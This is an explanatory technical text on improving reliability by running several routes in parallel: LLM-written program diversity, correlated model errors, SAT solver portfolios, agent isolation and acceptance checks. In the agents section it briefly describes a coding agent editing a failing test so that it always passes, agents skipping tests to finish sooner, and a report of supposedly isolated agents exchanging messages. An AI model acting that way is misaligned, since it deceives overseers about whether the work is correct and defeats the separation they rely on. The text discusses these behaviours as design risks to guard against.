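Almeida and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected programs that 14 models had written in four languages for three short contest problems, and thousands of programs that people had submitted before language models were common. They compared single programs with pairs, counting a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input.

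One of the problems, *3n+1*, asks for the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule produces from a range of starting numbers. Almeida and colleagues filtered the programs so that those remaining failed, on average, on one input in 10,000. At that failure rate, pairs of model-written programs failed about 3,300 times less often than single programs, pairs of human-written programs 168 times less often, and pairs with one program from each source about 6,300 times less often.

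Much of the contrast with the small gains from voting arises because Almeida and colleagues count a success when either program is right. This measures coverage, and a real system still needs a way to tell which program is right. Having one correct program may be enough in a protection system that shuts a machine down when either program calls for it, but not when two programs return different tax totals and the system has to choose.

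The ratio can also be large when faulty programs are not diverse. Suppose 99% of programs are perfect and the other 1% contain the same mistake, which makes them fail on the same 1% of inputs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0001. Both programs in a random pair contain the mistake with probability 0.0001, so the pair fails with probability 0.000001, which is 100 times lower than for a single program. The entire gain comes from the low chance of drawing two faulty programs. This effect is likely to be strong in the 3n+1 data, where about 96% of the commercial models' programs that passed the initial filter were perfect.

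On 3n+1, the model-written pairs achieved about a third of the 10,000-fold gain that independent failures would give at a failure rate of one in 10,000. They did much worse on *Factovisors*, which asks whether one number divides the factorial of another. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, where independence would give a factor of 100,000, model-written pairs gained a factor of 119, human-written pairs 212 and mixed pairs 407. Even the mixed pairs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

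At least for the 3n+1 problem, changing the programming language had a larger effect here than in the contest problems that Nogueira and colleagues studied. At a failure rate of one in 20,000, pairing a model-written C++ program with a model-written Java program reduced failures by a factor of about 44,000, compared with about 4,800 for pairs drawn from all the model-written programs. The factor would be 20,000 if the programs failed independently, so the C++ and Java programs tended to fail on different inputs. But this is only one problem, and Almeida and colleagues warn that figures at very low failure rates can be artificially high, because a single kind of fault may dominate the results once most faulty programs are gone.

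A weak route can also produce an impressive improvement ratio. On 3n+1, pairing human-written programs with programs from smaller, locally run models gave a ratio of more than 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive, since nearly all the reliability came from the human-written program. The ratio compares the pair with the average of its members, so adding a poor program worsens that average and raises the ratio.

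A higher temperature setting makes a model's choices more random. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the number of valid programs for Factovisors from 3,723 to 1,964. But the valid programs formed better pairs with one another, and at the highest setting a pair failed 4.7 times less often than a single program. Temperature made no difference when the programs were paired with human-written ones.

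Most of the models failed the third problem, *Factors and Factorials*, and changing the temperature made no difference. On nearly all of its 99 tests, more than a fifth of the model-written programs failed, while people found most of the tests only moderately difficult. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed constraints such as the exact output format. If so, different programs could solve the mathematical problem and still fail every test in the same way.

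### Protection against a shared compiler

Correct programs can fail together if they share a compiler and it turns them into faulty machine code. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that addresses this risk. It takes one C function as a reference and prompts a language model for differently written equivalents in C or Go. Each variant must compile, both alone and inside the original project, and pass the project's tests. A formal checker then tries to prove that the variant returns the same result as the reference on every input.

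The model produced 600 variants of 30 functions from widely used cryptography and multimedia projects. Of these, 455 passed the tests, but the checker verified only 170. In some cases the checker could not process the code. In others it found an error, such as a variant that returned a different number from the original for one pair of large inputs, which the tests had missed.

Galápagos runs the reference function and its variants together and stops the program unless all the results agree. In trials with three known bugs in the Clang compiler, Clang compiled the reference function to faulty code but compiled the variants correctly, so the program stopped instead of continuing with a wrong value.

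Because every variant is proved equivalent to the reference function, any mistake in that function, such as calculating the wrong circle, appears in all of them. The method does protect against compiler errors, and it guarantees equivalence, which separately generated programs lack. It applies only to functions without side effects, such as changing a stored value, because the system runs every variant each time.

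### Models that answer questions directly

A builder can also ask several models the same question and treat each answer as a route. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often such models make the same mistake. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

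Two models that are both wrong will usually agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose each model, when wrong, picks among three wrong options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When both are wrong, they will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), even if they choose independently. High agreement therefore does not prove that two models have the same defect, but it does reduce the value of a vote.

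Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to agree more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors than less accurate ones, even after allowing for these similarities. Kim and colleagues do not establish why, but they note that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one, which would make a better model more likely to choose them. They also cite research that found similar internal representations in different models.

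The selection of questions may also contribute. Accurate models answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with one especially plausible wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two accurate models that both gave the true answer would be counted as agreeing on an error.

Replacing a system's models with better ones can therefore raise their individual accuracy while reducing the benefit of having several. Knowing who supplied each model is not enough to predict how much their errors overlap. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong option on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

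Specialised fields add the risk that every model lacks the same information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, so a group chosen only for variety could include routes far weaker than the best one.

On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. If none of the models learned the relevant statute, another model of the same kind cannot supply it, but a route that looks up the law might. Manrique and colleagues consider grounding answers in authoritative sources promising, but they left such systems out of their comparison.

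Forecasting shows a similar lack of variety, though the evidence needs careful reading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro measured each error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

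This does not necessarily mean that the models reasoned alike, because subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts creates a correlation by itself. If two forecasters ignored the question and independently picked random probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, which is better evidence of a common bias. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but did not test them.

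The correlation is useful to someone averaging the forecasts, whatever its cause. If three forecasts have errors with equal variance and a correlation of 0.77, the error of their average still has about 85% of the variance of a single forecast's error.

### Changing the algorithm or the input

None of these experiments assigned specific, different algorithms to the routes. Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests that this could help if different inputs are difficult for each method. For the circle condition, a builder might have one route derive a formula and another try a short list of candidate circles. The candidates would be the circumcircle and, for each pair of points, the circle whose diameter joins them. The smallest candidate that contains all three points is the correct circle.

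Asking in general terms for an unconventional solution had little effect in Nogueira and colleagues' study, so it may be better to name the algorithm. But this requires some idea of where mistakes are likely, and a route that uses an unusual algorithm may simply be less reliable.

Paul Ammann and John Knight proposed another approach, *data diversity*, in 1988. The system runs the same program on several forms of one input, chosen so that the correct answer stays the same or the system can recover it. For example, many conditions in the Launch Interceptor Program depend only on distances and angles, which do not change if all the points rotate together. A program that fails because rounding puts a number on the wrong side of a threshold may succeed on the rotated points. Rotation will not help a program that calculates the wrong kind of circle, because that circle stays the same size.

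With a language model, a builder could rephrase the question, reorder the options or convert the units. Nogueira and colleagues changed the instructions about how to work but not the problem itself, so their result does not show whether these changes would help. Each new version must keep the question's meaning. If a paraphrase drops the word "foreign" from a question about tax on foreign orders, the model may correctly answer a different question.

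### Rules for choosing routes

The studies support some choices better than others. "Tested" here means that researchers measured a choice's effect on failures. That effect may not carry over to every task.

| Rule | Standing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the best single route before adding others | Tested | In Nogueira and colleagues, no combination beat the strongest model |
| Prefer different models to repeated attempts by one model | Tested | All twelve models gained more from other models in groups of three |
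| Choose models whose failures overlap little | Partly tested | The least correlated pair gained most, but on the same problems that revealed its low correlation |
| Vary the programming language | Tested, mixed results | A small gain across 224 problems and a large one on 3n+1, but the circle mistake appeared in all three languages |
| Vary the style of prompt | Tested, little effect | Effectiveness rose by 0.03 or less |
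| Raise the temperature | Tested on three problems | Almeida and colleagues found better pairs on two of them, but fewer valid programs |
| Clarify the specification before building the routes | Some support | The 2005 experiment by Cai and colleagues changed training and development rules at the same time |
| Assign a different algorithm to each route | Plausible | Theory supports it if the algorithms find different inputs difficult |
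| Give routes different sources of information | Plausible | The Colombian law benchmark excluded models with access to sources |
| Change the form of the input | Plausible for language models | The recent studies did not test it |

To apply the third rule, a builder needs one set of representative inputs with known answers for choosing the combination and a second set for checking it. When there are many possible combinations, some will show little overlap in failures on the first set by luck. The second set gives a fairer estimate of the overlap, and the builder can also use it to compare the chosen combination with the best single route.

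## Running the routes at the same time

After choosing the routes, a builder must decide how many to start, how to divide the processors among them, when to stop waiting and what to do with the routes that aren't selected. These decisions are simplest when a result is hard to find but easy to check, because then the main risk is that no route finishes in time. The standard example is *Boolean satisfiability*, or SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. A solver is a program that looks for values that make the whole formula true, or establishes that there are none. Checking proposed values only requires substituting them into the formula, so the selector can accept the first set that passes.

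### A race between two routes

Route A solves 80% of problems in 10 seconds but takes 10,000 seconds on each of the rest, so its average time is 2,008 seconds (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10,000). Route B takes 100 seconds on every problem. If the system starts both on separate processors and takes the first result, A finishes first on 80% of problems, after 10 seconds, and B finishes first on the others, after 100 seconds. The average wait is 28 seconds, much less than the average for either route.

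As long as the routes don't slow each other down, a race never has a longer average wait than its best member:

E[min(T_A, T_B)] ≤ min(E[T_A], E[T_B]),

where T_A and T_B are the times the two routes take on a problem. The gain is largest when each route is fast on problems where the other is slow.

Two processors working for 28 seconds use 56 seconds of processor time, which is also less than B uses alone. But this saving depends on stopping the slower route as soon as the faster one finishes. If both routes always run to the end, the wait is still 28 seconds, but the average processor time rises to 2,108 seconds per problem. Stopping a route can be hard because it may have started other processes or sent work to other machines.

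The system also has to check a result before it stops the other routes. Otherwise, if a route crashed after one second and returned an empty file, the system would accept that file and stop the routes that were still running.

Whether a second copy of A would help depends on why A is sometimes slow. If 20% of problems have a structure that A handles badly, every copy will share this failure and be slow on them. If A makes random choices and is slow only when they turn out badly, another copy may make better ones and finish sooner.

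| Routes | Average wait if the problem causes the delay | Average wait if chance causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,008 s | 2,008 s |
| A + A | 2,008 s | 410 s |
| A + B | 28 s | 28 s |
| A + A + B | 28 s | 13.6 s |
| A, restarted every 10 seconds | Never finishes on 20% of problems | 12.5 s |

If chance causes the delay, restarting A needs only one processor and does better than running two copies of A and one of B on three. If the problem being solved causes the delay, only running B helps.

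### Heavy-tailed run times

Chance can cause very long delays in real solvers. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, ran randomised search programs 10,000 times on the same problem. One problem was a partly filled 11-by-11 grid in which every row and column had to contain each of 11 symbols exactly once. Half of the runs finished after at most one *backtrack* (undoing a choice that led to a dead end), but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs needed no more than 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

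Gomes and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. In many problems, a few critical variables largely determine the rest. In scheduling, for example, once the most awkward tasks have a slot, the others are easy to place. A run that sets these variables well at the start finishes quickly, but one that starts with a bad choice may have to search a vast number of combinations, none of which is a solution, before it returns to that choice.

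Run times like these have a *heavy tail*. For large x, the probability that a run takes longer than x is approximately

P(T > x) ≈ C x^(−α), with 0 < α < 2,

where C and α are constants. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the time limit only halves the share of unfinished runs. When α is below 2 the variance is infinite, and when it is 1 or less the mean is infinite too, so the average of a series of measurements keeps jumping instead of settling down. A real search is finite and must end eventually, but the formula can describe it well over several orders of magnitude.

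Independent parallel runs make the tail lighter. The probability that all N runs are unfinished at time x is P(T > x)ᴺ, or approximately Cᴺ x^(−Nα), so the exponent is N times as large. If α is 0.5, three runs are enough for a finite mean wait and five for a finite variance. With three runs, quadrupling the time limit cuts the probability that none has finished to about an eighth of its previous value.

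Parallel runs also benefit from unusually quick finishes. In a scheduling problem for a 16-team sports league, about 1% of runs needed fewer than 10,000 backtracks, while the median was more than two million. At least one of 100 independent runs would finish within 10,000 backtracks 63% of the time. The median wait would therefore fall by a factor of more than 200 with only 100 times as many processors. Researchers call this *superlinear speedup*, and it reduces total processor time as well as the wait.

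Restarts take advantage of the same quick finishes on one processor. For a 20-by-20 grid with 5% of its cells filled, about 70% of runs failed to finish within 300 backtracks. When Gomes and colleagues restarted the program every four backtracks, only about 0.01% of attempts were unfinished after a total of 300. Restarts also cut the time for a logistics planning problem from 108 minutes to an average of 95 seconds. On a block-stacking problem that showed no sign of a heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23.

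Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on problems without a solution. A lucky choice helps less there, because the solver has to rule out every possibility. Running independent copies of one solver should therefore help less when a problem probably has no solution.

### Dividing the processors

Combining algorithms isn't always better than running one of them alone, although Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), who introduced the portfolio framework in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, claimed that their combined programs are "unequivocally preferable to any of the component algorithms". If one algorithm is more likely than another to finish within any given time, every processor running the slower algorithm would do better running the faster one. Gomes and Selman (2013) found in *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, first published in 1997, that a single algorithm dominated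 in this way on many of their problems.

The choice is harder when one algorithm is more likely to finish early and the other is more likely to finish eventually. If n₁ processors run algorithm 1 and n₂ run algorithm 2, without communicating, the whole set is unfinished at time t with probability

P(T > t) = P(T₁ > t)^n₁ × P(T₂ > t)^n₂.

Gomes and Selman did an equivalent calculation for two ways of filling an empty 20-by-20 grid, using the results of 10,000 runs of each. The "sprinter" was more likely to finish within five backtracks, and the "stayer" was more likely to finish within any larger number. With two processors, running the stayer on both gave the lowest average and the least variation. With five processors, two sprinters and three stayers had a lower average than five stayers, but slightly more variation. With 20 processors, running the sprinter on all of them was best, because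 at least one copy was then very likely to finish early.

The best way to divide processors between the routes therefore depends on how many processors there are. A ratio that works for two routes on two processors may not be best on twenty. A system with two good algorithms should not always use both.

To choose which solvers to run together, a builder can time each candidate on representative problems. For each possible set, the builder then takes the fastest time on every problem and averages those times. There may be too many sets to try them all, but Bach and Iser (2022) found that an approximate search produced sets practically as good as the best possible ones. In their study of solvers from the SAT Competitions of 2020 and 2021, the benefit of each additional solver shrank very quickly. The recorded times will be too optimistic if the solvers later share a machine and compete for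 its memory.

### When solvers share what they learn

The calculations so far assume that routes work independently. Modern parallel SAT solvers exchange information while they run, which makes them faster but no longer independent.

Most SAT solvers assign values to variables until they reach a contradiction, then record a new constraint, called a *clause*, that rules out the combination responsible. For example, if the formula cannot be true when x and y are both true, the solver learns the clause "x is false or y is false". That clause excludes a quarter of all assignments. When a solver sends the clause to the others, they do not need to search that quarter again.

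The classic parallel solver is a portfolio with clause sharing. It runs many solver threads on the whole formula, each with different settings, such as the order in which it chooses variables or how often it restarts. The alternative is to give each thread a separate part of the search space, but some parts may be much harder than others and leave most processors idle.

Sharing clauses can matter more than the differences between the threads. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere (2025), in *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design*, report that their solver MallobSat is fairly competitive even when all its threads start out identical, with the same random seed. Messages reach the threads at slightly different times, so each thread receives slightly different clauses and the searches diverge.

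Too much variety can make it harder for solvers to share their results. Solvers often simplify a formula by eliminating variables, and a thread that has eliminated a variable cannot use a clause that contains it. In an experiment on 768 cores, threads could import an average of 62% of the clauses sent to them, and about 22% of threads could use less than half. When Schreiber and colleagues turned off simplification in all threads, the system solved 12 more of the 396 test problems, but a solver running alone did significantly worse without it. The best settings for a route running alone may therefore not be the best when it cooperates with others.

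Sharing also lets an error in one thread spread to the others. If a bug makes one thread send out a clause that does not follow from the formula, the other threads may rule out every real solution and all report that the problem has none. Adding threads does not help, because they all rely on the same false clause. The usual safeguard is a *proof*, a record of logical steps that a separate program can check.

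*SMT-D* (Barrett and Reynolds, 2024) shares information more selectively. Its system works on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends SAT to formulas about data such as numbers and strings. A central manager decides which information to send to which solvers, to keep as much useful diversity as possible.

### What the competitions show

The annual SAT Competition tests solvers on a common set of problems. The 2025 figures below come from *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, by the organisers, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025). The 2026 figures come from *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by SAtRes, the Karlsruhe research group that develops MallobSat. The last column is the number of cores or threads multiplied by the time limit.

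| Competition and track | Processors | Time limit per problem | Problems solved by the winner | Largest possible processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 sequential | 1 core | 5,000 s | 327 of 400 | 5,000 s |
| 2025 parallel | 64 threads | 1,000 s | 337 of 400 | 64,000 s |
| 2026 sequential | 1 core | 5,000 s | 276 | 5,000 s |
| 2026 parallel | 32 cores | 1,000 s | 300 | 32,000 s |
| 2026 cloud | 800 cores | 200 s | 301 | 160,000 s |

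The extra processors mainly shortened the wait. In 2026 the 800-core system solved only one more problem than the 32-core system, but it had only a fifth of the wall-clock time. Even within that limit, it could use five times as much processor time. These comparisons are rough because the tracks used different solvers and machines, and the 800-core system was the only qualified entrant in its track.

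MallobSat won the parallel track in both years. SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) explains that the team jokingly called that year's version "not a portfolio solver", since its threads differed in little more than their random seeds and the values they tried first for each variable. MallobSat was the best solver on problems without a solution, which fits the view that clause sharing helps most when the solvers must rule out every possible assignment. The rival solver PL-PRS-Kissat was faster on problems with a solution, and MallobSat's overall lead was only about 3%.

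The 2026 winner still ran different methods side by side, but mostly to simplify the formula rather than search it. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*. It starts searching the original formula immediately while other programs try to simplify it. When one of them produces a simpler formula, a new search starts on that version and gradually takes over processors from the old search. The takeover is slower if the system has already been running for a long time. The original search therefore has a chance to finish if it was close to a solution, and the builder does not have to decide in advance how to divide the processors.

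The team also entered a version that checks its proofs as it runs. According to SAtRes, this version performed significantly worse overall but gave much greater confidence in its results. It used a different underlying solver, so the checking may not account for the whole drop in performance. Schreiber and colleagues also describe a larger setup of this version for many machines, which did not officially compete. It adds a few threads that specialise in finding solutions. The system prevents these threads from sending clauses to the others or declaring a problem unsolvable. They can only propose solutions, which are easy to check, so a bug in one of them cannot cause errors in the others.

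### A portfolio in daily use

Amazon Web Services uses a portfolio of solvers in Zelkova, a service that answers questions about who can access data stored in its cloud, such as whether anyone can read a certain file without logging in. According to the abstract of a talk also titled *Zelkova*, the service translates the access policy and the question into an SMT query and then calls the solvers. Five years after its launch, it was processing more than a billion queries a day. At that volume, if one query in 100,000 got stuck in a solver, at least 10,000 would get stuck every day, so even rare delays are worth avoiding.

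A solver's finding that outsiders can read the file is easier to check than a finding that they cannot, because the solver can give an example of a request that the policy would allow, and another program can test it. If the solver finds that they cannot, there is no such example, so the system has to rely on the solver, compare its answer with those of other solvers, or check a proof. Running several solvers does not protect against a mistake in the translation, because they all receive the same wrong query.

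### Starting the second route late

Running every route from the start is wasteful if one route usually finishes quickly. A less wasteful variant sends a second copy of a request only when the first is unusually slow. Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso described this technique in 2013 as a way to reduce delays in large online services.

Suppose a database answers 95% of requests within 50 milliseconds and the other 5% after a second. Sending every request to two servers would double the load, but sending a copy only when the first server hasn't answered within 50 milliseconds adds just 5% more requests. If the two servers are slow independently, only 0.25% of requests (0.05 × 0.05) are slow on both, and nearly all the others finish within 100 milliseconds.

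If the request itself is difficult, or both servers are waiting for the same overloaded disk, the copy will add load without helping. The request must also be safe to carry out twice, like looking up an invoice and unlike charging a customer.

The same idea works with different routes. In the race between A and B, the system could start A alone and switch to B if A has not finished after 10 seconds. The average wait would be 30 seconds instead of 28, but the processor time would fall from 56 seconds to 30. However, the builder has to know how long to wait before switching, which isn't necessary when both routes start at once.

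### When to stop if no result is certain

There may be no quick and reliable way to check a language model's answer to a legal question, so the system cannot just take the first result. It has to collect enough answers for the selector to choose from, but if it waits for every route, it takes as long as the slowest one. If five models each have an independent 5% chance of a long delay, at least one of them will be late on 23% of questions. The third answer to arrive will be late on only about 0.1% of questions, because at least three models would have to be slow at once.

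vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes software that applies such rules to language models. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running these models, built a router that can send one request to several of them. One mode limits how many models run at the same time. Another waits until a minimum number have answered successfully and then asks a further model to combine the answers. If that last step fails, the router can return the best valid answer it already has, so a failure in the final step need not waste the work of all the routes.

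Stopping early can distort the result if speed is related to correctness. An agent that skips the tests will usually finish sooner than one that runs them, so the first three of five answers may be worse than the last two. A builder can check for this by letting all the routes finish on a sample of tasks and comparing the early answers with the late ones. With a majority vote among five routes, the system can stop as soon as three agree, because the other two cannot change the outcome.

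### Agents that change things

A SAT solver that loses a race has no lasting effects once the system frees its memory, but a coding agent may have edited files, altered a database or sent an email. A recovery block tries its alternates one at a time, so it can restore the earlier state before starting the next. Agents that run at the same time each need their own copy of the state.

In the invoice repair, each agent would get its own copy of the same version of the code, its own test database and its own folder for temporary files. If the agents shared a folder, one could edit the failing test so that it always passed, and the others would test their patches against the altered file. For the same reason, the test suite that selects the patch should be outside every agent's workspace.

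Separate copies cannot isolate actions that affect the outside world, such as making a payment, emailing a customer or deleting a live record. The safest rule is to let agents prepare such actions but not carry them out. For example, an agent writes an email, and the system stores it and sends it only if the selector chooses that agent's attempt. If an agent needs a reply before it can continue, a simulated service can sometimes provide one. When it can't, running a single attempt is safer than letting several agents write to the same customer.

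Two agents may produce acceptable patches at almost the same time, so the program that applies the result must accept only one. It should also check whether someone has changed the main code since the agents made their copies. If so, the patch that passed the tests may no longer work, and the system has to rerun the tests on the combined code.

Shared notes are a less obvious connection between agents. If one agent wrongly records that the tax table is correct, the others may stop checking it and fail for the same reason. Sharing notes resembles clause sharing, but a program can prove that a clause follows from a formula, while an agent's note usually comes without proof. A cautious builder would let parallel agents share verified facts, such as test output, and keep their conclusions private until the selector has finished.

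A builder should also test whether the separation works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had been exchanging messages. One simple test is to put a unique phrase in one agent's workspace and look for it in the others' files and messages. Shared tools, such as a web service or a package store, need the same test, because one agent can leave information there for another to find.

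Logs from the losing attempts can show which routes fail on the same tasks, but only if those routes had time to finish, because a route that was stopped early might have succeeded. Letting every route finish on a small random sample of tasks provides this information while limiting the extra work.

### What all the routes still depend on

Parallel routes do not protect against the failure of something they all need. Suppose that each route is right 80% of the time, that the routes fail independently, and that they all use one model provider that is available 99% of the time. Even with a perfect selector, three routes succeed on 98.2% of tasks (0.99 × 0.992), and adding more routes at that provider cannot raise the figure above 99%. Moving one of the three to a second provider, with equally rare but independent outages, raises the success rate to about 99.0%, almost as much as adding seven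 routes at the original provider would.

| Shared part | How it can make every route fail | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler, which starts and stops the routes | It crashes, or stops all the routes too early | A standby scheduler that can read the saved state of each task |
| Shared data | Every route reads the same wrong tax table | A second source, and checks on the data before the routes start |
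| Provider | An outage or a limit on requests blocks every model | Routes at different providers, or one that runs locally |
| Selector | It crashes, or rejects every correct result | A simpler fallback check, and an alarm when it rejects unusually many results |

Running many routes can cause some of these failures. Twenty agents started at once may exceed the provider's request limit, even though each alone would stay well below it. On a single machine, one route can use so much memory that the others crash. Schreiber and colleagues start fewer solver threads for very large formulas to save memory. Capping each route's memory and requests keeps one route from taking resources the others need.

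A standby scheduler may repeat an action if the main scheduler applies a patch or sends a payment and then crashes before recording it. To prevent this, the system needs to give each action a unique number, and the service that carries out the action must reject any number it has already processed.

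## Selecting by a check on the result

If the selector can recognise a right answer, the system can solve every problem that at least one of its routes solves. This is practical when checking a result takes less work than producing it, or at least not much more. For example, nobody can find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number with today's computers, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them takes a fraction of a second.

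For most problems, a complete check is less convenient, so the builder has to decide how much to check. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983) gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. The test checks that the output is in order and has the same total as the input. To save time, it doesn't check that the output contains the same numbers, so a faulty program that turned the list 5, 2 into 3, 4 would pass.

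A full check can even take more work than the operation it checks. Adding one item to a heap (a partly ordered data structure) of a million items takes about 20 steps, but confirming afterwards that the whole heap is still in order takes about a million. Melliar-Smith recommended checking each operation instead, by confirming that it made the required change and altered nothing else. He thought it optimistic to expect a test to take only a tenth as much work as the main calculation, and more realistic to expect about the same amount.

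### What a pass establishes

| Check, strongest first | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Every step of the proof follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement may differ from what the user meant |
| Full recomputation | A second method gives the same result | Both methods may use the same wrong rule or data |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the chosen inputs | Its results on other inputs, or the expected results themselves |
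| Plausibility limits | The result lies within a reasonable range | Any error that stays within the range |

In the invoice example, a plausibility limit might reject any tax above 30% of the order, but it would miss a domestic rate of 20% charged on an order that should be tax-free. A test suite would catch that mistake if it included an order from an affected country. Recomputing every invoice with a separately written program would catch it for all countries, unless both programs use the same outdated tax table. A formal proof could show that the program applies the table correctly to every possible order, but not that the table is correct.

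### The recovery block step by step

The recovery block, which runs its alternates one at a time, relies entirely on such a check. Melliar-Smith describes the procedure as follows:

1. The system marks a recovery point. It then saves the old value of each outside variable just before the program first changes it, which is cheaper than copying everything.
2. The main procedure runs. If it crashes or exceeds its time limit, it has failed.
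3. If it finishes, the system applies the acceptance test. The test can compare new values with the saved ones but must not change anything.
4. If the result passes, the program continues and ignores the other alternates.
5. If the result fails, the system restores the saved values, runs the next alternate and applies the same test.
6. If no alternate passes, the whole block fails. When it is part of a larger recovery block, the larger block restores its own earlier state and tries its own next alternate.

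For the sorting program, the alternates are two fast methods followed by bubble sort, which is slow but simple. Alternates can also do less than the main procedure. In another of Melliar-Smith's examples, a program has to add an item to a sequence, and its last resorts are to issue a warning and drop the item or even the whole sequence. The acceptance test allows this because it requires only a consistent sequence that the rest of the program can use.

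*A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) calls the acceptance test the most crucial part of error detection in this scheme. Engineers can discover fairly easily that a test is too strict, because the system can log every rejection for them to examine, but a test that is too lenient is harder to find because a wrong result that passes looks like a success.

Recovery blocks can also make upgrades safer. NASA staff suggested using a newer version of a flight-control program as the main procedure and keeping a simple, thoroughly validated one as the alternate. If the new version's result fails the acceptance test, the old program takes over. The test must be as well validated as the old program, because it determines when the switch happens.

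Anderson, Barrett and colleagues applied software fault tolerance to a realistic naval command and control system. They ran the system through a variety of simulated tactical situations and reported a significant improvement in reliability.

### Distributed recovery blocks

An ordinary recovery block is slowest when the first result fails the acceptance test. Suppose the main procedure takes 40 milliseconds, the alternate 60 and the test 5. If the first result passes, it is ready after 45 milliseconds, but if it fails, the second is ready only after 110 milliseconds, plus the time to restore the earlier state. An aircraft or a factory controller may not be able to wait that long.

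In *Distributed execution of recovery blocks*, Kim and Welch (1989) avoid most of this delay by running the two procedures on different machines at the same time. In the example, the alternate's result would have passed its test after 65 milliseconds. The scheme also handles hardware faults, because the second machine can take over if the first stops. Kim and Welch tested its speed on two networks of microcomputers and concluded that it was feasible for real-time use.

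*Adaptive Fault-Resistant Systems*, by Goldberg, Gong and colleagues, describes the scheme. Both machines hold both procedures and the same acceptance test. The *primary* machine starts with the main procedure and the *shadow* machine with the alternate. The primary sends the shadow its choice of input, so that both work on the same data. If the primary's result passes the test, the primary sends it out and the shadow sends nothing, even if the shadow's result also passes.

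If the primary's result fails the check or the primary misses its deadline, the shadow sends its own result, if that result has passed, and the two machines exchange roles. The failed machine, if it is still running, returns to its earlier state and runs the other procedure on the same input. This brings its copy of the data up to date, so it can serve as the new shadow. If the shadow fails first, the primary continues as before. A third machine can act as a shadow for the first two and send a result only when both have failed.

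Running the procedures in parallel requires a second machine whose results the system rarely uses. Goldberg and colleagues therefore developed an adaptive version that can switch to trying the procedures in turn on one machine when processors are scarce and the task can tolerate a slower recovery.

Like an ordinary recovery block, the scheme releases a wrong result from the primary if that result passes the test, even if the shadow has the right one. It does not compare the two results. A simple comparison would often raise false alarms, because the procedures may legitimately give different answers. A builder could still record large disagreements and examine them later for signs that the test is too lenient.

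### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

Suppose a route is right with probability p, the check always accepts a right result, and it accepts a wrong result with probability f. An attempt then produces an accepted right result with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted result is right is therefore

P(right | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

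| p | f | Probability that an accepted result is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

When only one attempt in 100 is right, a check that catches 95% of wrong results still leaves five out of six accepted results wrong. If a check accepts every right result and a fraction f of wrong ones, it multiplies the odds that a result is right by 1/f. When the chance p that an attempt is right is 0.1, a check with f = 0.05 raises the odds from 1:9 to 20:9. For accepted results to be right 99% of the time at the same p, f would have to be about one in 900.

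More attempts make it more likely that the check accepts something, but they do not change these probabilities. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, a system that makes independent attempts and returns the first accepted result does as follows:

| Attempts allowed | Nothing accepted | Returns a right result | Returns a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 20.9% | 54.6% | 24.6% |
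| 50 | Under 0.1% | 68.9% | 31.0% |

After 50 attempts, coverage is 99.5%, so almost all remaining failures come from the selector. Running the attempts in parallel and picking an accepted result at random gives the same figures.

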